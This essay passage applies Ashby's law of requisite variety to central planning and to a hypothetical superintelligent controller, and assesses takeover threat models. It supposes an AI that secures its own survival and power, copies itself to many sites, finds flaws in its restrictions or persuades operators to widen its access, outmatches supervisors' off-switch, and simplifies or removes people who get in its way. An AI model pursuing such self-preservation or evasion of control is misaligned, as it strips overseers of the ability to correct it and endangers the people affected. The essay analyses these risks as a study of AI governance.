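Nesting also creates disputes about who decides. Community policing, in which officers work closely with local people, drew support from the police studies of the 1970s and spread widely across the United States. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites later research suggesting that it has generally been ineffective, and blames the way federal, state and local agencies manoeuvre around each other. This explanation fits Ostrom's principle that higher levels should respect local rules. It also means that adding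 levels can spoil an arrangement that worked with one, since a department that needs to please federal officials may pay less attention to the neighbourhoods it patrols.

### A planner against simulated markets

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero reported a benchmark that compares a central planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with some error, works out the required outputs by input-output analysis and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The "meta-market" adds smoother prices and larger reserves. The benchmark scores each system on 11 failings, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combines the scores into a loss, where lower is better.

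| System | Mean loss in ten simulated economies | Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.1018 | 8% |
| Market | 0.3072 | 78% |
| Meta-market | 0.2679 | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in all ten economies under each of 25 ways of weighting the failings. Fernández Salguero also used a program to search for conditions in which the planner would lose. The program found none, but it took only 18 search steps for each type of economy.

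He nevertheless says this doesn't show that planning is better. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and with 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors should end up empty. In a representative economy, 61 did (40.7%). No firm can move into an empty sector, however high the price goes. The simulation therefore leaves out the response Hayek's argument depends on, in which somebody notices a shortage and fills it.

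The market firms also don't buy materials from each other, so a shortage of tin can't raise the price of goods made from it. This may help the firms, because they can produce without obtaining any inputs. The planner, by contrast, gets the full table of inputs and a summary of local conditions that a real planner would have to collect. It also has a rule that raises essential goods towards 94% of demand, which is one of the main things the score rewards. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero in every run, whatever the planner does.

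The benchmark also doesn't test polycentric planning, despite the paper's title, because its regions don't decide anything. Fernández Salguero proposes a version in which planners and firms face the same production network, firms can enter new sectors, and regional bodies hold budgets and negotiate with the centre. He expects the planner would then probably no longer win every time.

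## Judging whether one superintelligent controller could match the world

Fernández Salguero's simulated planner ran an economy of 140 firms, using figures that a real planner would have to collect. A superintelligent controller would face the real economy and everything around it. Such a controller would be a single AI system, or one directed group of copies, that is far more capable than any human and aims to regulate the world. Nobody has built one, but we can still judge the idea as we would any regulator, by identifying which variables are essential, what disturbs them, what the regulator can sense and compute, what it can do, and how fast.

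Ashby thought that large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, though people who fail to regulate them tend to blame their size. A regulator with fixed capacity can still choose how to use it. An ecologist who can't control every infection, for example, might control the viruses and leave the bacteria alone. Whether one superintelligent controller could match the world therefore depends heavily on what it is trying to hold steady.

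### Three aims of control

People who argue about whether an AI could "control the world" often have different aims for the AI in mind. The AI might try to regulate everything that anyone cares about, down to whether a particular child's shoes fit. It might steer broad aggregates, such as unemployment and the price level. Or it might control only a few variables, such as its own survival and its supply of electricity and chips, and leave the rest unregulated.

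| Question | Regulating everything | Steering aggregates | Holding a few variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential variables | Each person's health, home, work and so on | A few totals, with wide limits | Power, hardware, freedom from interference |
| Disturbances | Almost anything anyone does | Events big enough to move a total | Faults, shortages and opponents |
| Sensing | Much that nobody records | Surveys, prices, samples | Its own equipment and likely threats |
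| Computing | Linked decisions about billions of people | Modest | Modest, unless opponents are ingenious |
| Means of action | Hands and tools everywhere | Taxes, interest rates, budgets | Spare sites, stockpiles, allies |
| Speed | Often seconds | Usually months | Milliseconds for a cyberattack, years for a chip factory |

If a central bank chooses among eight possible interest-rate changes eight times a year, its decisions carry at most 24 bits a year. It can still influence inflation because the range of acceptable inflation is wide and millions of firms and households work out their own responses to the rate.

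Regulating everything has neither advantage. Suppose each of 8 billion people has only one problem a day, and each problem calls for one of 1,000 responses. The controller's decisions would total about 80 billion bits a day, more than a trillion times as many as the central bank's. A computer could output that many bits in seconds. But it would first have to find out what each person's problem was, and then something would have to carry out 8 billion responses. In the child's case, somebody has to notice that the shoes pinch and deliver a better pair.

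Keeping a few variables steady is much easier. If a data centre can lose its electricity, cooling or network connection, there are eight combinations of working and failed services, and three backup systems cover them all. If the controller keeps copies of itself at ten sites, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all ten that year is one in ten billion. But opponents would look for a flaw that all ten sites share, so the risks wouldn't be independent. How hard it is to keep those few variables steady depends mostly on who is trying to stop the controller and what they can do.

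The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. That agency, which could be a world government or an AI, must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It wouldn't have to regulate everything. It could keep a few variables within tight limits, steer some aggregates and leave everyday decisions to individuals, so the objection that no mind could manage every detail of the world doesn't refute Bostrom's idea.

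### Three magnitudes

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist at 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second, and each character conveys only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. At 10 bits a second each, 8 billion people produce 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, a second, which a single modern optical fibre can carry.

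The figure doesn't account for people sleeping, repeating themselves and copying each other, which would lower it. It also omits weather, viruses, machines, other AI systems and everything that people notice or know but never express, which would raise it. Collecting the data, which the figure also leaves out, would take sensors around every person on Earth.

People also affect each other. Using one bit to record whether each pair of people is linked takes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ bits, or 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes). Most pairs have never met, though. If each person has 500 links, a list of only the links that exist takes about 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. But one bit per pair can't distinguish a marriage from a debt, and it doesn't cover larger groups. One bit for every group of three people would take about 10 billion exabytes.

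If the controller needed a table with a separate response to every possible pattern of links between pairs, the table would have about $2^{3\times10^{19}}$ entries. That number alone has about ten billion billion digits, so nobody could build the table.

That mainly rules out the table and doesn't prove that no controller could match the world. Ashby's law requires a regulator to have enough different responses, but not to list them in advance. A program that sends a card to every linked pair gives a different output for every pattern, yet it takes only a few lines because it deals with each pair separately. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, mentions a similar puzzle about telephone relays. Shannon had calculated that a relay network able to carry out any possible switching function would need an absurdly high number of contacts. Relays were practical anyway because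 the functions engineers wanted could usually be split into smaller ones.

The size of the table does matter if any link could change the right response to any other. Ashby thought such systems were rare. He wrote that in a world where everything affected everything else, turning a page might change the lights and start a table moving, and no organised life could survive. An economy is more tightly connected than a room, because its industries compete for the same workers and materials, but it is far from that extreme.

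### Bremermann's limit

Physics also limits how much a controller could compute. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer has to represent information physically, for instance as energy levels. By Einstein's equation, the energy available to a computer of mass m is at most mc². By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring energy more finely takes longer. In a time Δt, the computer can therefore process at most

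$$\frac{mc^2}{h}\,\Delta t$$

bits, where h is Planck's constant. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, which Bremermann rounded up. He called his bound generous, since a real machine would also need mass for measuring equipment and extra bits for correcting errors. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that current computers are nowhere near it.

Bremermann calculated that a computer as massive as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits. This is vastly more than a controller would need to record what people do and whom they know, but very little for a search through every possibility. Even if checking a pattern took only one bit of processing, the computer could check every possible pattern of links among at most 25 people.

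Ashby drew two conclusions from the limit in his journal, which appear in its index under *Bremermann's limit*. In 1965 he wrote that nobody could select one thing from more than $10^{10^{47}}$ possibilities. In 1966 he wrote that nobody could study an arbitrary relation with a "cylindrance" above 270. Cylindrance is, roughly, the number of variables that have to be considered together because the relation can't be broken into smaller ones. (He published a paper on the limit's consequences in 1968, which Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists.)

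The two numbers differ so much because selection can be very fast when each question eliminates half the remaining possibilities. Ashby's book gives the example of finding one atom in the visible universe, which he took to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but asking which half of the universe holds the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would find it in just over four minutes at one question a second. An arbitrary relation among 270 yes-or-no variables allows no such shortcut, which leaves about 10⁸¹ combinations to check.

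Problems that require more than 10⁹³ bits of processing are usually called *transcomputational*. *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post by two computer scientists, sets out to explain why Bremermann's limit "is not a limit". A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A hundred names can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, but a computer can sort them alphabetically with fewer than 600 comparisons. A superintelligent controller would likewise depend on finding structure in the world, and extra intelligence wouldn't help where there was none.

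### Amplifying regulation

Ashby thought that people, despite their limited minds, could build a regulator more capable than themselves through what he called amplifying regulation. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers decides to telephone Green instead of Brown, a choice of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. By choosing what the secretary should look for, the man brings about a much larger selection than his own.

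A designer could do the same with a society. Ashby imagined requiring fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income above £500 a year for every family. The designer would connect the economy to a machine built to keep making random changes until all three conditions held. The Homeostat worked this way, with four needles in place of the economy and some 300,000 combinations of settings taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby didn't know in advance which combinations would bring the needles back to the centre.

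The machine can therefore have far more capacity than its designer, but it still needs information from outside. Somebody has to choose the conditions, and the machine has to get readings of the disturbances and the results of each trial from the world. Random changes provide plenty of candidates but no information about which is right. An introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper treats the environment as a joint designer of any machine that learns from experience. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still applies, so even a superintelligent controller can't create more order than its information about the world allows.

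Trials also take time. If one policy in 1,000 works, and the economy takes three months to show the effect of each, the machine will need 250 years on average. To shorten the search, Ashby suggested searching in a model, drawing on past knowledge and, where possible, adjusting each part separately. A system with 1,000 parts and 100 settings for each has 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the parts are independent, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one a second. A superintelligent controller might build an excellent model, but it would need data to build it and trials to check it wherever the policy was new.

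Ashby's machine would also stop at the first arrangement that met the three conditions, whatever that arrangement did to variables nobody had specified.

### Whether many copies are one controller

A controller could add capacity by copying itself. A million copies could each look after about 8,000 of the world's people full time. Copies that always did the same thing would have no more variety than one, so the added capacity comes from their seeing different things and responding differently. Those differences also make them hard to coordinate.

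At 10 bits a second per person, each copy would take in 10 kilobytes a second. If every copy sent all its input to every other, each would receive 10 gigabytes a second, and the network would carry 10 million gigabytes a second. If each passed on only a thousandth of its input, each would receive 10 megabytes a second, which is easy to handle. But the copies would then need a filter, which can discard the wrong things, just as a manager's can.

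Distance causes delay too. Sandberg's review of the physical limits on very large computers covers communication as well as memory, speed, gravity and heat. A signal needs a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world. To a copy that thought a million times as fast as a person, that would be like waiting more than a day for each message. The fastest copies would find the delay longest, so they would have the most reason to act without waiting for the others.

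The copies may also diverge as they learn from different districts. Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation is in control only if the goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with its overall goals and with each other. Two copies that each aim to keep their own district supplied with electricity could compete for the same transformer, even though they started with identical code. The controller could reset every copy to a common version each night, but it would lose whatever they had learned that day unless it could merge their knowledge first, and the identical copies would share the same mistakes.

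A million copies could coordinate much better than a million officials, because copies can pass on skills exactly and have no family or career to distract them from the common goal. They might count as one controller in setting goals, but they would be many regulators in matching the world's variety. They would still have to coordinate, and all the difficulties of delegation and nesting would apply to them.

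There is little evidence about how well large groups of copies would cope. The incidents that Telukunta and colleagues studied don't show how far copies with the same goal diverge. In a useful test, copies of one model would run every branch of a retail chain for a year, with some free to learn locally and others reset each night. Researchers could compare the two groups' profits, conflicts between branches and the resources spent on communication.

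### Intelligence and the means of action

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that what an AI system is able to do matters more than how intelligent it is. By "control" Luuk means the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access, which is close to what Ashby means by responses. Luuk writes a system's competence as

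$$IKC + KC + C$$

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. Every term contains C, so a brilliant system that can't act or communicate achieves nothing. A system with great authority can have a large effect even if it is stupid and ignorant.

Luuk tests part of this in a simulation of agents that look for useful discoveries. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance p of picking a useful one is

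$$p = r + (1-r)\,\beta$$

A more intelligent agent's advantage is its own p divided by the other agent's.

If half the hypotheses are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as a less intelligent one with β = 0.1. If one in ten is useful, it is 4.8 times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast. Each test takes the same time for both agents. When tests took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, up from 9.4.

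Luuk uses this against the idea of a "fast takeoff", which Bostrom describes as an AI becoming superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. If dominance requires new physical technology, the experiments will take months or years. Bostrom replies in effect that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012.

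The ceiling of nine follows from how the model defines intelligence, so we can't use it to estimate how large a real superintelligence's advantage would be. A better scientist may also design one experiment that replaces ten, but in the model intelligence never changes the resources a test requires. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation isn't an empirical model of deployed systems and leaves out discovery by reasoning alone.

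In the simulated digital world, compulsory approvals cut the more intelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, but this is true only of the ratio between the agents' completion times. If one agent needs 10 days and the other 86, and approvals delay both by 32 days, the ratio falls from 8.6 to 2.8, but the more intelligent agent still finishes 76 days earlier.

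Ashby's law supports Luuk better than the simulation does. A controller with only three responses is limited to what those responses can achieve, however intelligent it is. But this holds only while the list of responses is fixed. An intelligent controller may find a flaw in the software that restricts it, or persuade an operator to give it more access. Luuk recommends requiring several people, or a physical key, to approve critical actions, and accepts that purely digital systems without such barriers could fail very quickly. Restricting what a controller can do therefore seems the best protection in the short run, but it becomes less reliable as the controller has more time to find a way around the restrictions.

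### Whether complexity protects people

Dominating the world doesn't require regulating everything in it. Governments have dominated populations without understanding most of what went on in them. Sceptics often argue that the world is too complex for any AI to control. They are probably right that no AI could regulate everything, since it would lack much of the necessary information and people would keep changing what they did in response to it.

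Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that a controller can sense, model and correct only some of the effects that its own machinery has on the world. Any effect that helps the machinery persist or multiply will tend to spread, whether or not the controller has noticed it. Ellen concludes that the machinery will eventually create conditions that suit it and kill humans, even if the controller tries to prevent this.

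One critic replied that whether a mind can manage its own effects depends on the mind and the world, and that it's easy to imagine simple worlds where a mind could do this. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted but not proved that evolution would overwhelm control. Ellen answered that critics must first show that the evolutionary pressures are simple enough for the machinery to model.

Ashby's law supports Ellen's premise that no controller can regulate all its effects, but not his conclusion. A controller has to regulate only the effects that would push an essential variable outside its limits. It could also reduce the variation on which evolution works, for example by checking every copy of its code against the original. Those checks would do less to stop harm from its factories, such as a pollutant that nobody measures. Ellen has identified a real danger, but critics don't have to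 prove that harmful effects will be corrected, because the burden of proof is on those who claim that control is impossible.

Complexity also gives people little protection against disruption. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. An AI that could never run a country's food supply might still ruin it, because breaking something usually takes less variety than keeping it working. Suppose again that a disturbance leaves a clock's hand at any of the twelve hours. Making sure the hand always ends at 12 o'clock takes twelve responses, while making sure it never ends there takes only two, leaving it alone or moving it on one hour.

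The law also limits the people supervising a controller. At 10 bits a second each, 1,000 supervisors could contribute at most 10,000 bits a second, far too little to check billions of decisions. They too would do better to control a few variables, such as their ability to cut off the controller's electricity. But the controller might be trying to control the same variable, and it would have ten sites while the supervisors would have only one switch.

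## Judging whether such a controller would simplify the world first

A controller that can't match the world's variety could try to reduce it. German foresters did this by planting only spruce, and Tanzanian officials by moving people into planned villages. Both had far less power than a superintelligent controller would have. Whether the controller would do the same depends on its goals and on how much effort simplifying the world would take compared with responding to it as it is.

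### The cost of simplification

Suppose a controller has to deal with 30 bits of variety to keep its essential variables within limits. It can deal with r bits by developing responses, at a cost of r², and remove a bits by simplifying the world, at a cost of 2a². Both costs rise steeply because the controller uses the easiest methods first. Its problem is to

$$\text{minimise } r^2 + 2a^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r + a = 30$$

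Total cost is lowest when an extra bit of response costs the same as an extra bit of simplification. These cost about 2r and 4a respectively, so r must be twice a. The controller therefore chooses r = 20 and a = 10, at a total cost of 600, compared with 900 for responses alone and 1,800 for simplification alone.

People may react to simplification by finding new things to do. If each bit of simplification leads people to add half a bit of new variety, it removes only half a bit overall, and the constraint becomes r + a/2 = 30. The best value of a then falls to about 6.7. If people added a full bit for each bit removed, simplification would not reduce variety at all.

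| Assumption | Response (bits) | Simplification (bits) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 20 | 10 | 600 |
| Each bit of simplification provokes half a bit | 26.7 | 6.7 | 800 |
| Simplification costs a quarter as much | 10 | 20 | 300 |
| Responses cost a quarter as much | 26.7 | 3.3 | 200 |

A more capable controller won't necessarily simplify the world more, because it may find both imposing rules and handling disturbances easier. If the effort required for each fell by the same proportion, it would still choose 20 bits of response and 10 of simplification.

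These figures only illustrate the trade-off, and the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. The first bit of simplification costs very little here, so the controller always does some. If every bit of simplification cost 70, the controller would do none, because even the thirtieth bit of response costs only 59. Removing 10 bits is also more drastic than it sounds, since it leaves only one in every 1,024 possible states.

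The controller's time horizon also matters. If responding to a disturbance takes 100 units of resources a year, and a single act of simplification that prevents it takes 1,000, the simplification breaks even after ten years. A controller that expects to last for centuries would find this more attractive than a politician who faces an election in two years.

### From standard plugs to removing people

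Simplification can be anything from a minor convenience to mass killing.

| Means | Example | Goal that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | One type of plug for every appliance | Almost any, because standards save effort |
| Monitoring | Cameras at every power station | Early warning of threats |
| Fewer permitted actions | A ban on private chip factories | Preventing rivals |
| Replacing people with predictable machines | A port with no human staff | Steady output without strikes or mistakes |
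| Removing people | Expelling or killing a population | Any goal that gives those people no weight and treats them as an obstacle |

Unlike the other means, monitoring mainly gives the controller information. It reduces variety only if people stop doing things when they know someone is watching.

A controller that tries to regulate everything has the most to gain from a simpler world, because that aim creates the largest load of the three aims of control. But if its essential variables include each person's health and freedom, the harsher means of simplifying the world would defeat its purpose. A controller that steers aggregates can rely largely on standards and monitoring, since many differences between people cancel out in a total.

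A controller that holds only a few variables steady could leave most of life alone, yet be the most dangerous kind to people who get in its way. It would have a strong reason to restrict anyone who could cut off its electricity, and if human survival isn't one of its essential variables, nothing in its goals rules out killing them.

### Surveillance and protest

A strong actor can constrain the world with little effort, partly because a few well-chosen interventions can prevent many events. Suppose any one of five people could organise a protest in a town, and the police have an independent 50% chance of stopping each of them. At least one organiser will succeed 97% of the time. If AI raises the chance of stopping each organiser to 99%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 5%, without the police having to restrict anyone else.

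Those odds are invented, and organisers would adapt, perhaps by meeting in person without their phones. The real effect is hard to measure because governments probably buy more surveillance where they expect unrest. A study that compared towns with and without the technology might even find more protests where the police had it. A better study would follow similar towns before and after the police adopted it.

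A government's power to constrain people also depends on more than surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even autocrats have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so some degree of popular support. A government that could replace most of these people with AI would risk much less by restricting everyone else.

### Narrowing that nobody intends

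Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a loss of human influence that no government or AI has planned. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, people would have less money to spend and less power to strike. Firms that kept humans in charge might lose to firms that didn't, so humans could lose influence without any AI seeking power.

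People might stay well off while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified projection, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't prove that people were safe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this argument only makes things worse. In practice, people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and the expectation of powerful AI might itself cause major conflict before the technology arrived. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This is a good reason to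 expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, so their claim that the loss could be "effectively irreversible" remains a conjecture.

People could also lose influence without society becoming more uniform. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change and spread more extreme ideologies, which would add variety. They compare the possible future of human culture to the present position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. Their argument supports the idea that people could lose control without anyone intending it, but only partly supports the idea that society would become simpler.

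### Whether language models make people more alike

The evidence for unplanned uniformity is better in writing and brainstorming. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people each wrote four metaphors, on subjects such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. One group worked without AI, another received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors but received suggestions for explaining them. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the others its group wrote on the same subject, so a higher number means less diversity.

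| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike only when the AI supplied the ideas, and when it helped with the explanations, those became more alike too. Readers who didn't know which writers had used AI rated the second group's metaphors as more fitting and better explained than those written without AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the kind of help that made the collection less diverse.

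Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the effect grows as more people use the same AI. They collected 800 scientific hypotheses and 800 short stories. Let D<sub>H</sub> be the average difference between two works written without AI, D<sub>A</sub> the average difference between two written with it, and D<sub>HA</sub> the average difference between one of each. If a fraction x of people use AI, diversity is

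$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

Suppose D<sub>H</sub> is 0.6, D<sub>A</sub> is 0.3 and D<sub>HA</sub> is 0.65. When a quarter of people use AI, diversity is still 0.6, because the AI-assisted works are alike but differ from everyone else's. When everyone uses it, diversity falls to 0.3. An early survey could therefore miss the loss of diversity. In the actual data, diversity generally fell as more people used AI, and it fell fastest when they copied the AI's answers.

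Other studies also find a loss of diversity, though its size varies widely. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found a large loss of 0.86 standard deviations. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

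This uniformity may depend on how companies train their models and how people use them. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used the basic GPT-3. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that GPT-4's product ideas for students had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.221 for people's ideas. But newer models produced more varied ideas, and combining ideas from several companies' models or giving a model varied personas brought diversity close to the human level. Personas worked less well for Dong and Yakura's metaphors, where the best simulated group reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI.

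So a controller that wanted more variety from its models could probably get some. But these experiments involve short tasks, and people who write similar metaphors may still live differently. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) comes closer to everyday behaviour. It found that the complexity of online writing varied less after ChatGPT launched, although an observational study can't rule out other causes. None of this research measures whether people who use AI also become more alike in how they work, vote or raise children, which would matter much more to a controller.

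### Reasons to keep variety

People who think differently may find things that a controller would miss. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 503 people and an AI model play a game of guessing a hidden word from scores for how close each guess was in meaning. In most versions, players took turns and passed on their best guess. In a typical game, 37% of the words were unique when only the AI played, compared with 58% when people and AI played together. The average best score was 65 for the AI alone and 88 for the mixed groups. When the hidden word was "compass", the AI on its own kept returning to groups of related words, such as musical instruments.

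More variety wasn't always better, though. People who played a whole game alone had 86% unique words but did worse than the mixed groups. A controller might also get some of the benefit without people, since a mixture of two different AI models scored 73. It would only have a reason to preserve variety that helped it achieve its goals. A controller whose only goal was a steady electricity supply might keep a few inventive engineers but have no reason to keep poets.

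Uniform systems can also fail together. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research showing that when many people or organisations rely on one model, their errors and decisions can become correlated. A controller that understood this could keep seed banks, spare parts and several designs of each machine. These should protect it against the failures it foresees, but it may not know which differences will matter in a failure it doesn't foresee. A patient controller therefore has a strong reason to avoid extreme simplification, but it could do so without preserving any particular person's way of life.

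Another objection is that a controller has to simplify the world while the world is still complicated. If it can't regulate people as they are, it may not be able to make them simpler either. It could, however, proceed in stages. Suppose the world has 100 districts and the controller has 10 units of spare capacity. Simplifying a district takes 10 units for a year and then permanently frees half a unit. Using only its original 10 units, the controller would need a century to simplify every district. If it also used the capacity it freed, it would need about 37 years. But if each simplified district needs more than half a unit to suppress resistance, the controller's spare capacity shrinks and the process stalls. The objection is therefore convincing where people resist effectively, but weak where they accept each step or barely notice it.

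People would be best protected if the controller valued their choices. Human variety would then be one of its essential variables, and reducing it would count as a failure of regulation. This wouldn't rule out every constraint. For example, drivers who all keep to the same side of the road give up one choice and can travel much more safely.

How the controller values variety matters. Suppose its penalty for simplification rises from 2a² in the original model to 20a². It will still remove about 1.4 bits of variety, because small losses are penalized so lightly. A firm lower limit on variety would prevent this, but someone would have to define what the limit protects. If the controller only counted options, it could abolish elections and still keep the count high by offering 1,000 breakfast cereals.

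### Who could contest the choice of essential variables

People would therefore want a say in which variables the controller treats as essential. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Legislators can question a central banker, for example, because they and their advisers can judge the answers. They might be unable to judge a superintelligence's answers even if it concealed nothing.

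Rost tests a modest proposal in which a superintelligence has a limited mandate, humans can override it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost finds that even if the superintelligence sincerely tries to do its job, the proposal fails on legitimacy, resilience, freedom from domination and limits on scope. Better technology might solve the remaining two problems, holding the superintelligence accountable and ensuring that it accepts correction.

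Separate safeguards may fail together. Suppose a court, a legislature and an auditor each have an independent 10% chance of missing an abuse. All three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if all three depend on the same ability to understand the controller, and lack it 10% of the time, they will all miss the abuse one time in ten.

A limited mandate could also grow. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the superintelligence had done well at the first ones, and people might accept action beyond its mandate in an emergency. Rost thinks independent review of the mandate's limits could help, and that several AI systems checking each other could make the arrangement more resilient.

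Rost takes these criteria from democratic theory, so one could object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions have a mixed record on the same criteria, which suggests that the test isn't rigged. But this won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter. The better reply is that judging results also requires independent evidence, and the controller could influence the statistics people use to judge it.

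But people can disagree with a controller's goals without understanding its reasoning. Someone who can't follow its plan for the food supply can still say that they want to keep their farm. They will find it harder to contest a claim that keeping the farm would cause a famine elsewhere, because that depends on a prediction they can't check. Even a clear objection achieves nothing unless people can make the controller change its plan.

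### Lock-in

Lock-in means that people can no longer change an arrangement in practice, even if most of them want to. Simplification can cause lock-in by removing the responses people would need to make the change. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change one's goals as a loss of control in itself, so a society could lose control even while the system it set up is working as intended.

Simplification also destroys information. If it turns any of 1,024 possible arrangements into the same one, nobody can tell from the result which arrangement came before. Restoring the original takes 10 bits of information from somewhere else, such as an archive or people's memories. A controller could keep detailed records, but these won't preserve much tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. After a generation,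 few people might still be able to run things without the controller, even if it offered to give up control.

Lock-in becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. If people have a 5% chance each decade of discovering a serious mistake in the choice of essential variables, they have about a 40% chance of discovering one within a century. Only a society that could still change its choice would be able to correct the mistake.

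Some lock-in protects variety. A constitution that makes elections very hard to abolish limits later governments but lets voters change almost everything else. The same principle could reasonably apply to a controller, which could adopt a standard plug fairly freely but could not take away people's ability to replace it. A rule that every restriction expires after ten years unless people renew it would also help with bans and monitoring, but it could not bring back a language that had lost its last speakers without leaving records, or people the controller had killed.
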